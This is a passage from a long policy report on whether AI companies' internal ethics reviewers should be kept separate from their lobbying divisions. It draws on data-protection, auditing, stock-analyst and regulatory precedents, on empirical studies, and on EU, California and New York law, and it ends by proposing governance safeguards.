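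Proximus argued that the officer's other job was only advisory and involved no decisions about how the company used personal data. A&L Goodbody's *Belgian DPA issues €50,000 fine for DPO’s conflicting company roles* reports that the regulator disagreed. An internal audit may involve reading employees' emails or collecting records about them, and the head of the department is responsible for how it handles that information. As data-protection officer, the same person would have to judge whether the department had handled it lawfully.

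The Belgian regulator found a conflict even though the four jobs Proximus had combined all involve checking on other people. A shared concern with misconduct may therefore not be enough reason for a company to put ethics review, compliance and legal work together.

### The X-FAB test

In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered what counts as a conflict of interest for a data-protection officer. The employee, identified as FC, had worked for the German chipmaker X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In 2015, X-FAB and other companies in its group also made him their data-protection officer. They removed him from that post in December 2017 at the request of the regional data-protection authority. He sued and won in two German courts before the case reached the CJEU.

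FC's case was awkward because the law protects data-protection officers from this sort of removal. German law goes further than the GDPR and allows an organisation to dismiss them only for a serious reason. The EU court accepted that countries may add such protection, but held that it must not keep someone in the post who can no longer do the job independently, since the protection exists to preserve that independence.

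The court then ruled that an officer cannot hold duties that involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data". National courts must apply this test case by case, looking at how the organisation works and at its internal policies. In June 2023 the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2023), Germany's highest labour court, ruled against FC. A works council decides what personal data it needs from the employer and what to do with it, so its chair would be checking decisions he had helped to make. The German court based its decision on the chair's prominent role in representing the council, and left open whether an ordinary member could be the data-protection officer.

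The EU court's test deals mainly with self-review. If a data-protection officer decides that an app should keep its users' locations for two years, she has determined part of how the company uses data, and can't impartially judge whether two years is too long. Suppose instead that she has no say over the app, but spends one day a week asking legislators to relax the rules on location data. She might pass the test, because she determines nothing about how the company uses data.

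She might also fail, because a few paragraphs earlier the court stated the principle more broadly, writing that an officer can't have duties that "could impair the execution of the functions performed by the DPO". A judge could reasonably decide that lobbying against a privacy rule impairs someone's ability to enforce it. The court didn't address that question because FC's case didn't raise it.

### When the officer argues the organisation's case

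The closest thing to a ban on advocacy is in guidance for the EU's own institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates bodies such as the European Commission, says a data-protection officer must not represent their institution before the EU's courts in any data-protection case, even one in which the officer had no earlier part (EDPS, 2025). It argues that representing the institution in one case would damage the officer's independence "not only in the case at hand, but also in general", partly because colleagues would stop seeing the officer as impartial.

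The guidance doesn't bind companies, but they have a similar problem when they hire a law firm as their outside data-protection officer and then ask it to defend them in court over data protection. Regulators have already warned companies that this could create a conflict.

The EDPS also addresses several pressures that an AI reviewer might face. It prefers officers to sit outside any operational department. If an institution places its officer in one for administrative reasons, nobody there may require the officer to get advice approved before sending it. Top management must contribute to the officer's appraisal, so that it doesn't depend entirely on a head of department. Delaying an officer's promotion because of their work, or even threatening to, can count as an illegal penalty. An institution needs the EDPS's consent to dismiss its officer.

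The EDPS is particularly concerned about part-time officers because their appraisals may concentrate on their other work. This is a practical example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about neglected tasks. The EDPS also calculates that an officer who spends 10% of a 200-day year on data protection has 20 days for it. Two meetings of the officers' network can take eight of those days, including travel, which leaves 12 to oversee privacy across an entire institution. Microsoft's part-time champions might face similar constraints.

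In practice, some organisations depart from the rules. In 2023, 25 European regulators looked into how organisations treat their data-protection officers, mostly by questionnaire. The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) compiles their results. In the median country, about 14% of respondents said their officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the law forbids, and 17% said the officer took part in decisions about using personal data. Fewer than half of the officers with a budget controlled it themselves. About 17% of respondents did not expect the officer to report to top management at all.

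Few respondents, at most 4.35% in any country, reported that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalised for doing their job. However, most respondents represented the organisations, which had little reason to admit this. Where organisations and officers answered the same question, the organisations gave more favourable answers. On average, 61% of organisations said they followed their officer's advice very well, but only 47% of officers agreed.

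Up to 15 of the 25 regulators saw likely conflicts of interest or threats to independence. By then the GDPR had been in effect for five years, breaches could lead to fines, and there was a published definition of a conflict of interest. A company that adopts similar rules voluntarily, without a regulator checking, should expect to break them at least as often.

### An AI reviewer in global affairs

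The members of DeepMind's AI responsibility team who moved to Google's global affairs division have the same basic difficulty as auditors, compliance officers and data-protection officers, though their legal position is very different. They judge the organisation that employs them, and an executive above them argues its case to outsiders.

| | US auditor of a listed company | US compliance officer | EU data-protection officer | AI reviewer |
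|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require the post? | Yes | In some industries | In many organisations | No general requirement |
| Does the person need a licence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| What do they judge against? | Accounting standards | Laws and company rules | The GDPR and company policies | Mostly company principles |
| What limits advocacy? | A ban on lobbying for audit clients | Official advice, mainly in healthcare | A ban on conflicting duties | Company policy, if any |

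The health department's advice would most clearly rule out Google's arrangement. Walker is chief legal officer as well as head of global affairs, so the reviewers now work under someone who is both the company's top lawyer and its top lobbyist. The ban on auditors' lobbying is harder to apply to Google. It protects investors who rely on an outside auditor's signature, whereas everyone knows that an internal reviewer works for the company. The ban becomes more relevant when Google tells governments that they can rely on its internal tests, because the reviewers' findings then serve partly as an audit.

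The European rules might allow the move. Under them, an officer's division matters less than what the officer does, who can give them orders and whether they have access to top management. A reviewer in global affairs who never helps with lobbying, sends findings straight to the chief executive and has some protection against a vindictive appraisal would meet much of the EDPS's standard. A reviewer who drafts testimony about Gemini's safety probably would not. Google hasn't published enough about the new reporting lines to show which description fits.

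Rules like the GDPR's would also have addressed the staff's complaint about access. Under the GDPR, an organisation must involve its data-protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in everything that concerns personal data, and the EDPS recommends consulting the officer while a project is still being planned. Google's reviewers have no such legal right, so if Gemini's developers tell them about a new feature two weeks before launch, they can complain but can't cite a law.

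The lack of a legal mandate also makes an ethics team easier to abolish. A listed company that drops its auditor has to hire another, and a bank or hospital that dismisses its data-protection officer has to appoint a successor. Microsoft was free to abolish its Ethics and Society team without replacing it. People who know their employer doesn't have to replace them will be more careful about whom they offend.

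An auditor can refuse a manager's order by saying "I would lose my licence", which is a complete answer and makes the refusal less personal. An AI reviewer can only say that the request seems wrong to them. Compliance officers and data-protection officers do not need a licence either, so this difference is easy to exaggerate, but data-protection officers can at least call a regulator.

The most serious difference is probably that AI ethics review has no settled standards. An auditor who lets a client count next year's sales as this year's has broken a written rule, and another accountant can discover it from the records. A reviewer at Google has to decide whether a chatbot's benefits substantially exceed its foreseeable risks, and if pressure from the policy side shifts that judgement a little, a second reviewer can't prove it.

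Vague standards also give lobbyists more to lobby about. Ernst & Young's subsidiary wanted laws that would help its clients' businesses, and nothing suggests it was trying to rewrite the rules of auditing. But an AI company's lobbyists often want to influence what counts as adequate testing and who gets to check it. The policy director at Larkfield was telling legislators they didn't need a law requiring outside tests. If the director had succeeded, nobody outside the company could have found the reviewer's mistakes.

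## Does separating judgement from advocacy improve judgement?

The SEC punished Ernst & Young for lobbying on behalf of its audit clients without finding that the lobbying had changed any audit. The ban on such lobbying, like most rules that separate judges from advocates, is based on the plausible belief that people judge better when nobody rewards them for a particular verdict. Researchers have tested this belief on pollution auditors, stock analysts and government agencies. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of AI reviewers, so the best evidence comes from these other fields.

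### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who measures its air and water pollution on three visits and reports the results to the state regulator. An auditor who honestly reports high pollution can therefore lose a customer.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement at 233 factories for two years and left another 240 as they were. They chose the factories at random, so any large difference between the two groups was probably due to the changes.

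At the 233 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and factories could not replace them. The auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Under the old system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

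The engineers also checked some factories audited under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors put 93% of these factories within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass looked more believable than a much lower reading. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

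The changes made such false reports about 80% less likely. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at factories that could not choose or pay it than at factories that could. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest reports apparently reduced pollution mainly where a bad report led to punishment, so an AI company whose executives ignore their reviewers would gain little from more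 accurate reviews.

Under the old system, auditors already worked for different companies from the factories they checked. An audit firm could check the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor who cheated. These safeguards achieved little while the factory chose its own auditor. Moving AI reviewers to another division might achieve equally little if the head of policy still had a say in their promotion.

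Duflo and colleagues made several changes together, so they could not tell how much each one helped. They argue that the changes depended on one another. A factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat checks would do less good if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible for it at the same time. The researchers also caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

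### Stock analysts after the 2003 settlement

Investment banks earn fees by helping companies sell shares and buy other companies. They also employ research analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. An analyst who criticises a company may lose the bank a client, and during the internet boom of the late 1990s some analysts published flattering research to help their banks win business. In 2003 and 2004, 12 banks settled the resulting cases for $1.5 billion (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*).

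The settlement imposed a communication firewall between analysts and bankers, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). Its other requirements included independent funding for research and standard disclosures, according to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The stockbroking industry's own regulators also adopted new rules. These applied to every brokerage, while the settlement at first covered only the ten biggest (Madureira, *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, 2004).

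There is good evidence that the conflict affected what analysts wrote. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, found that analysts were more optimistic when their employers had banking business at stake, especially during the boom. Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2023), in *Analysts’ Advice on IPOs and Regulations*, found that before the rules changed in the United States and the European Union, analysts in both places were more optimistic about a newly listed company if their own firm had helped to manage its share sale.

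In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative after the rules changed. The two results are related, since investors learn more from any one recommendation if an analyst who covers 100 companies recommends 40 of them rather than 70. In an earlier abstract of the study, Wang and Kadan concluded that the rules had "partially achieved their goal" of limiting the influence of banking on research.

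The rules probably also left investors with less information. Many brokerages replaced a five-step rating scale with a three-step one, so analysts had to give the same rating to good and outstanding investments. Positive ratings also became rarer, so neutral and negative ones became more common. A neutral rating doesn't help an investor much if it covers everything from a decent company to a mild disappointment.

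After the settlement, analysts made extensive use of a "top pick" label to single out their favourites, according to *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Banking clients were more likely to receive the label, so the old conflict of interest may have continued in a new form. But top picks were also better investments than ordinary buy recommendations. Institutional investors, but not ordinary ones, could tell good top picks from bad ones.

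Whether the flattering research of the 1990s fooled many people is less clear. From share prices and trading volumes, Agrawal and Chen concluded that investors as a whole recognised analysts' conflicts and discounted their opinions. A share's performance in the year after an analyst revised a recommendation was unrelated to the size of the analyst's conflict. That is encouraging for investors, who can compare several analysts' views of a company and then see how its shares perform. A legislator who hears about an AI company's internal tests usually has nothing to compare them with, and so is probably closer to the ordinary investor.

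The studies of what changed after 2003 also can't show that the firewall alone caused the improvement. The collapse in internet shares and the scandal would have made many analysts more cautious without any new rules. The banks also paid large penalties and had to follow several requirements at once.

In June 2025 two of the banks, Piper Sandler and Stifel, asked a court to free them from requirements they called "onerous". That December the SEC agreed to end the remaining requirements, subject to court approval, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). It cited a 2015 rule on analysts' conflicts from FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, supported the decision in *Time to Move On*. Neither body was saying that separation had failed, because FINRA's rule also deals with conflicts between research and banking.

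### Agencies that promote and police the same industry

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics complained in the 1960s and early 1970s that its safety programmes were too weak. In 1974 Congress split it into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety, and a separate agency, which took over development.

The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it is hard to know whether it made reactors safer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened under the new regulator. One accident proves little, though, and the old commission might have done worse.

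In his dissertation *Structured to Fail?*, later a book, Carrigan (2012) compared the scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes between 2002 and 2008 for achieving their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, while the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was still about nine points after he allowed for the agencies' budgets and political leanings.

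This supports separation, but not quite for the reason its supporters usually give. Regulatory and other programmes at the mixed agencies scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2. If those agencies had neglected regulation for their other work, their regulatory programmes should have scored worse. Confusion may explain part of the gap between mixed agencies and the rest, since 29% of staff at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere.

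The scores are also an imperfect measure, because they came from President George W. Bush's budget office, which tended to rate agencies with conservative reputations more highly. Only 11 of the 144 agencies did nothing but regulate. A mixed agency didn't necessarily promote the industry it regulated, because one that wrote rules and funded research would count as mixed.

A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), is more relevant to the problem of promotion. It reports that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. An agency that both inspects a company and helps it expand would have this difficulty, as would an employee who tests a model and then lobbies for it.

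Carrigan's main case study makes it harder to defend a simple rule about splitting agencies. The Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing what the Journal of Petroleum Technology calls the largest offshore oil spill in US history. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency's "conflicting missions" must be divided, and separate bodies took over leasing, safety and revenue.

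Some of the agency's scientists told a journalist that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks, a complaint similar to those of Google's researchers. One said that staff were "not allowed to conclude that the drilling will have an impact".

Carrigan nonetheless doubts that the agency's structure explains as much as its critics believed. The revenue staff worked in a different place from the offshore staff, with different skills and largely separate computer systems, so they had little influence on safety. This separation also made it hard for the two groups to share data, and a 2007 review recommended more coordination. Leasing and safety staff did work closely together. The government had arranged this in 1982, after two separate agencies had duplicated some of each other's work and overlooked other tasks.

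A conflict between leasing and safety was therefore possible, but Carrigan attributes much of the agency's behaviour to outside pressure. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and the public increasingly wanted more oil from American waters. They might have put the same pressure on a separate safety agency. He concludes more generally that two jobs with conflicting goals can still belong together if they require enough coordination. Internal barriers reduce the conflict but also make coordination harder.

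In July 2026 the Interior Department reversed part of the split by reuniting the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). The department had said it wanted better coordination and would keep its safety standards (Bloomberg Government, *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul*, 2026). Democrats in Congress objected to losing the "firewall" between development and safety (Office of Rep. Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

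The merger will be a poor test of the effects of separation because the administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20% and to give the new agency more kinds of mineral leasing to manage. If accidents increase, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts caused the increase.

The 2010 split was no better as an experiment. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* credits the split to an independent commission's recommendation, but a Department of the Interior order dates the original decision to May 2010, within weeks of the explosion. Governments often reorganise an agency just after a disaster, when its record is at its worst and would probably improve without the change.

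### Companies that give compliance its own boss

Companies also tend to reorganise after a scandal, which makes it hard to tell whether independent compliance officers prevent misconduct. Carnival, the cruise operator, had committed environmental violations since at least the 1990s. In August 2019 it appointed its first chief ethics and compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive (Baer, 2020). *Should Compliance Report to the General Counsel?* (Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics, 2013) noted that several legal settlements, including Pfizer's, had required compliance to report to a company's leaders instead of its general counsel.

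Some invented figures show how badly this can mislead a researcher. Suppose 500 companies are in risky businesses and 500 in safer ones, and that separating compliance from the legal department cuts the chance of a serious violation by a third in both groups. Most of the risky companies have separated the two, often after a scandal, and most of the safer ones haven't.

| | Compliance under the general counsel | Separate compliance |
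|---|---|---|
| Risky companies | 100 companies, 30 violations | 400 companies, 80 violations |
| Safer companies | 400 companies, 24 violations | 100 companies, 4 violations |
| Total | 500 companies, 54 violations | 500 companies, 84 violations |

A researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that separation made misconduct more common. A researcher could also wrongly credit separation for a company's good conduct when the company separated the two departments because it already cared about obeying the law.

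This problem probably affects *To control or to compromise?*, a study of violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies whose compliance chief held a more senior position were more likely to break the law. The researchers suggest that promoting the compliance chief can make a company's policies more aggressive. But a company that does business in corrupt countries has more opportunities to pay bribes and more reason to appoint a senior compliance officer. Auditors also charged companies with prominent compliance chiefs more, even when no violation had occurred. The researchers took this as a sign that auditors saw a risk in the promotion, but the auditors may have known which companies were already risky. The study also measured the compliance chief's rank, not their independence from the general counsel.

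Surveys of compliance programmes are also inconclusive. Mont (2015) reported data from LRN, a firm that advises companies on ethics and compliance, which suggested that programmes under the general counsel tended to be more effective. LRN cautioned that this might not mean the structure itself was better. The Global Legal Post similarly reported a study in which general counsels who doubled as compliance chiefs ran more effective programmes than independent compliance officers did. The same study included a warning that such people "stand on a slippery slope", because the two jobs conflict.

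Compliance officers often disagree with those results. In a survey reported by Corporate Compliance Insights, officers who worked under the legal department were more than twice as likely as others to call their reporting structure ineffective. One complained that in a dispute, "Legal wins by default". These officers know their own workplaces well, but those who have lost several disputes with the legal department may be biased about whether it should be in charge. An officer's satisfaction also doesn't necessarily reflect the company's compliance record.

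Comparing the same company before and after it separates the roles would avoid only some of these problems. A company that has just paid a large fine will usually behave better for a while, whoever its compliance officer reports to. Directors are supposed to hear from these officers, but *Board Compliance* (2018) found very little empirical work on what boards do about compliance.

### How well each result applies to an AI company

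To be useful to an AI company, evidence has to show that separation caused an improvement and come from work that resembles AI review. None of the four bodies of evidence does well on both counts. The table ranks them from most to least useful.

| Evidence | Does it show cause and effect? | Does the work resemble AI review? |
|---|---|---|
| Stock analysts | Fairly well | Closely |
| Pollution auditors | Very well | Partly |
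| Government agencies | Weakly | Partly |
| Compliance officers | Hardly at all | Closely |

The stock analysts had much the same problem as an AI reviewer. They worked for companies that profited from favourable opinions, they had to use their judgement, and outsiders relied on what they wrote. An AI company that separated its reviewers from its lobbyists could reasonably expect fewer flattering verdicts, but it should also watch for vaguer ones. Reviewers who no longer felt any pressure to praise a model might start to describe every model as needing "further monitoring", which, like an analyst's neutral rating, would give readers little useful information.

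A complete ban on communication between reviewers and lobbyists would be harder to justify than it was for banks. Bankers had little legitimate need to influence an analyst's opinion of a client, but lobbyists need to know what reviewers have found. The analysts' experience therefore supports separate funding and management more than it supports a ban on communication.

The Gujarat trial is the best experiment of the four, but pollution is easier to measure than most of the harms AI reviewers worry about. Its results apply best to tests that produce a number, such as how often a filter fails, because a second tester can repeat them. They apply less well to judging whether a chatbot's benefits outweigh its risks. There may also be less to gain at an AI company, because Gujarat's auditors were falsifying readings on a large scale and there is no comparable evidence against AI reviewers.

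Carrigan's averages are weak evidence about any single organisation, but his argument about coordination is useful. Reviewers need constant contact with the engineers who build a model, but can give lobbyists their findings once a test is finished. Separating reviewers from lobbyists should therefore disrupt coordination less than separating them from engineers. Google did the opposite when it moved DeepMind's AI responsibility team in 2026.

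Compliance officers come last, even though their job is probably the most like an AI reviewer's. The studies can't show whether separating the roles changed how companies behaved or whether companies separated them because they had behaved badly. Researchers would have the same problem with an AI company that gave its reviewers a new boss after a scandal.

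## What does the law require, and which safeguards are available?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York forbids a company from putting its AI reviewers in the division that lobbies. The EU's law on large online platforms comes closest, because it requires a compliance function that reports directly to the company's leadership. But it applies only to platforms and search engines, so it doesn't cover most people who test AI models before release. They depend mainly on safeguards their employer chooses to adopt. Several of these safeguards would work without moving anyone to another division, and Google already gives some of them to the staff who check its compliance with EU competition law.

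### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 41, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires each provider to set up a compliance function that is "independent from their operational functions" and has enough authority and resources to do its job. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body, usually the board. The provider can't remove the head without the approval of the management body, which is also accountable for preventing conflicts of interest.

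Article 41 doesn't mention lobbying, and a company could argue that its policy division isn't an operational function. That argument would be weak for the head of compliance. A head who took orders from the chief lobbyist would probably not be reporting directly to the board, and spending half the week arguing for looser platform rules would be an obvious conflict of interest. More junior compliance officers have less protection, because the rules on reporting and removal apply only to the head.

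The bigger gap is in what the law covers. Compliance officers must make sure that the company has identified the risks its platform poses, for example to children or elections. If Google adds a chatbot to its search engine, that work includes the chatbot's effects on users. Testing whether an unreleased Gemini model would help someone make nerve agents is outside that work, so the researcher who does it isn't a compliance officer, even though Google also owns the search engine.

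### What auditors found at Google and Meta

Platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit, as Google (2025) notes in its response to one. Google Play's auditor is Ernst & Young, which the SEC fined in 2014 for lobbying on behalf of companies it audited. In its report on the year to May 2025, published by Google (2025), Ernst & Young gave positive opinions on the compliance function's independence, its access to the board and the arrangements against conflicts of interest, although its overall opinion of Google Play was qualified because of breaches of other rules.

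The auditors interviewed managers and read charters, job descriptions, organisation charts and excerpts from board minutes. They also read papers on the head compliance officer's replacement and found that the board had approved it. These are sensible ways to establish that a reporting line exists, but they would probably not reveal that an officer had toned down a warning before a board meeting, because the minutes would record only the milder version.

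The board belongs to Google Ireland Limited, a subsidiary that has to ask its American parent to take some of the steps needed to comply. An officer can therefore have excellent access to the board even though its directors don't control the product.

Google also wrote some of the benchmarks for the audit. The law requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, which Google defined as measures that reduce a risk or keep it stable, in proportion to its severity and likelihood. Ernst & Young could reject a company's benchmark as inadequate, but its professional standards prohibited it from writing one. AI review has fewer settled standards, so an outside auditor would depend even more on the company's definitions.

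Meta's results are harder to interpret. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its first DSA audit showed full compliance and that none was "adverse", but these totals show little about its compliance with any single duty. Its filings under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, are more specific. The DMA also requires an independent compliance function. Meta (2024) wrote that product, engineering, policy and legal staff all worked on DMA compliance, while the compliance function reported directly to an independent board committee. Andre Mintz still headed the function in March 2026, and Meta (2026) wrote that its controls were "continuing to function well".

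That is Meta's own assessment. Still, the arrangement resembles what some Facebook employees wanted in 2020. Policy staff contribute their knowledge, and the people who check the result can reach the directors separately.

A platform that dislikes its DSA audit can hire a different auditor, as X did. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than others in the industry and faulted X on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X replaced FTI with BDO instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. Factory owners in Gujarat could also replace their pollution auditors before the experiment there ended that practice.

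Zornetta (2026) examined audit reports from 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified companies' disclosures. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on favourable audit opinions, such as those Google Play received.

### The EU's code for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Google's and Meta's heads of global affairs, Kent Walker and Joel Kaplan, announced their companies' decisions.

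The code's safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A board committee or similar body oversees the company's work on these risks. The executives who run research and product development are responsible for managing the risks day to day. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. Internal or external auditors tell the board whether the whole process is adequate.

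To avoid conflicts of interest, the code recommends that the executive who monitors the risks not also be in charge of research or product development. This addresses the self-review threat but not the advocacy threat, because an executive who runs lobbying could still do the monitoring. Google's AI responsibility team may therefore fit this rule better in global affairs, where Google moved it, than it did in DeepMind.

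A more general passage might help the reviewers. Signatories are supposed to encourage a healthy risk culture, partly by giving staff who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives to reach unbiased conclusions. If a reviewer's promotion depended on the defeat of a bill, a regulator could reasonably object under that passage. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models since August 2026, but it would first have to find out how the company decided promotions.

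### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow it. The company chooses those practices, so it could comply with a framework that describes a review team inside global affairs.

The law's whistleblower protection is more useful. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, whichever division they work in. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken this law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell their officers and directors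 about the reports at least once a quarter, which gives reviewers a limited way to reach the board.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. At Google, it might well cover a tester who found that a model could help with nerve gas, but probably not a colleague who found that a chatbot made lonely users more dependent on it, even though a policy executive could more easily soften the chatbot study. Many of DeepMind's staff work in London, where Californian employment law is unlikely to help them.

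SB 53 also limits lobbyists slightly. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A policy director who had read a reviewer's memo would find it harder to claim good faith. Closer contact with reviewers would therefore increase the director's legal risk, and a cautious lawyer might respond by keeping the memo from the director.

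New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53 on published safety frameworks, and it gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so employees would have to rely on the state's general labour law. Like SB 53, it lets companies decide where reviewers sit within the organisation.

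### Three lines of defence

Many large companies use a model called the three lines of defence. The people who build and sell a product form the first line and manage its risks. Risk and compliance specialists form the second, and advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors form the third, and check the work of the other two and report to the board. The EU code's four responsibilities largely match this model, but they also specify the board's role.

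*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, applies the three lines of defense model to AI companies. A company that clearly assigns responsibility for each line is more likely to notice a risk that every team has left to another. Meta's departments may have left risks to one another in this way when they approved the chatbot standards.

Most AI reviewers belong to the second line of the three lines model. Lobbyists don't fit neatly into any line, and the model alone wouldn't require a company to separate them from reviewers. But the third line, internal audit, could check whether sharing a division had done any harm. An auditor with access to the files could take 20 reviews from the past year, compare each first draft with the final version, and ask the reviewers about every change, all within a few weeks. Outsiders trying to work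 out who had softened Google's research papers could not do this because they lacked that access.

Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that such auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also noted that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last limitation would be a serious problem for the draft-comparison exercise, because an auditor who knows little about AI may not realise that "could be more robust" has replaced "fails".

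### Safeguards that leave the reviewers where they are

Internal auditors, like AI ethics reviewers, work for the company they judge. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards require the head of internal audit to report directly to the board, which must also authorise that person's appointment and removal. An AI company could give its head reviewer the same terms while leaving the team in global affairs.

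Having the head reviewer report directly to the board helps when an executive wants to keep bad news from the directors. But directors may meet only a few times a year and know little about AI, and the reviewer isn't really reporting directly if the head of global affairs edits the slides. The board should meet the head reviewer privately at least once or twice a year, though this takes up directors' time and executives may resent it.

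Requiring the board's consent to dismiss the head reviewer protects that person from being sacked over an unwelcome finding. But a determined executive could still keep the head in place and give the interesting work to someone else. The rule also doesn't directly protect the rest of the team, and it could make it harder to remove a head reviewer who is bad at the job.

Protecting the budget stops an executive from punishing the team by cutting its funding, but a fixed budget leaves less for each model when the company releases more of them. A team with $6 million a year can spend $1 million on each model if the company releases six, but only $500,000 on each if it releases 12 the next year. Tying the budget to the number of releases would solve this, though the company would pay for some tests that minor updates don't need.

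Guaranteed access to models matters most for a team that has just moved away from the developers. A useful guarantee would specify which versions reviewers can test and how long before release, and require developers to tell reviewers when work on an important feature begins. In the invented case of the chatbot that brings up old confidences, such a rule would have given the researcher three months for the study. But each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak, and developers will complain about the interruptions. They may also follow only the letter of the rule by sending a notice too vague to plan a study around.

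Reviewers could also have a right to publish their findings, or at least to record their dissent. Publication puts more pressure on the company, but some findings would help criminals, so security staff need time to remove dangerous details. A deadline would keep that check from delaying publication until after a vote.

Recording dissent takes far fewer resources. A reviewer who disagrees with a release writes a page explaining why, and it goes to the board unedited. Internal auditing standards similarly require a head of audit to tell the board if they think managers have accepted too much risk and can't persuade them to change course. At Larkfield, recording dissent would have preserved the reviewer's first, blunter version of the memo. Company lawyers may dislike creating a document that a court could later demand. Nervous reviewers might also object to every release to protect themselves,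 and directors would then soon stop reading the objections.

A company can easily rule that no reviewer's bonus depends on a bill or a lobbying target. This removes the most direct incentive, but reviewers who own shares still gain when lobbying succeeds. If a reviewer owns $200,000 of shares and the defeat of a bill raises the price by 2%, she gains $4,000, which is unlikely to corrupt her. A promotion worth $80,000 a year is a much bigger temptation, so the company should also keep policy executives out of decisions about reviewers' promotions. Someone outside the division would then have to learn enough about the reviewers' work to judge it.

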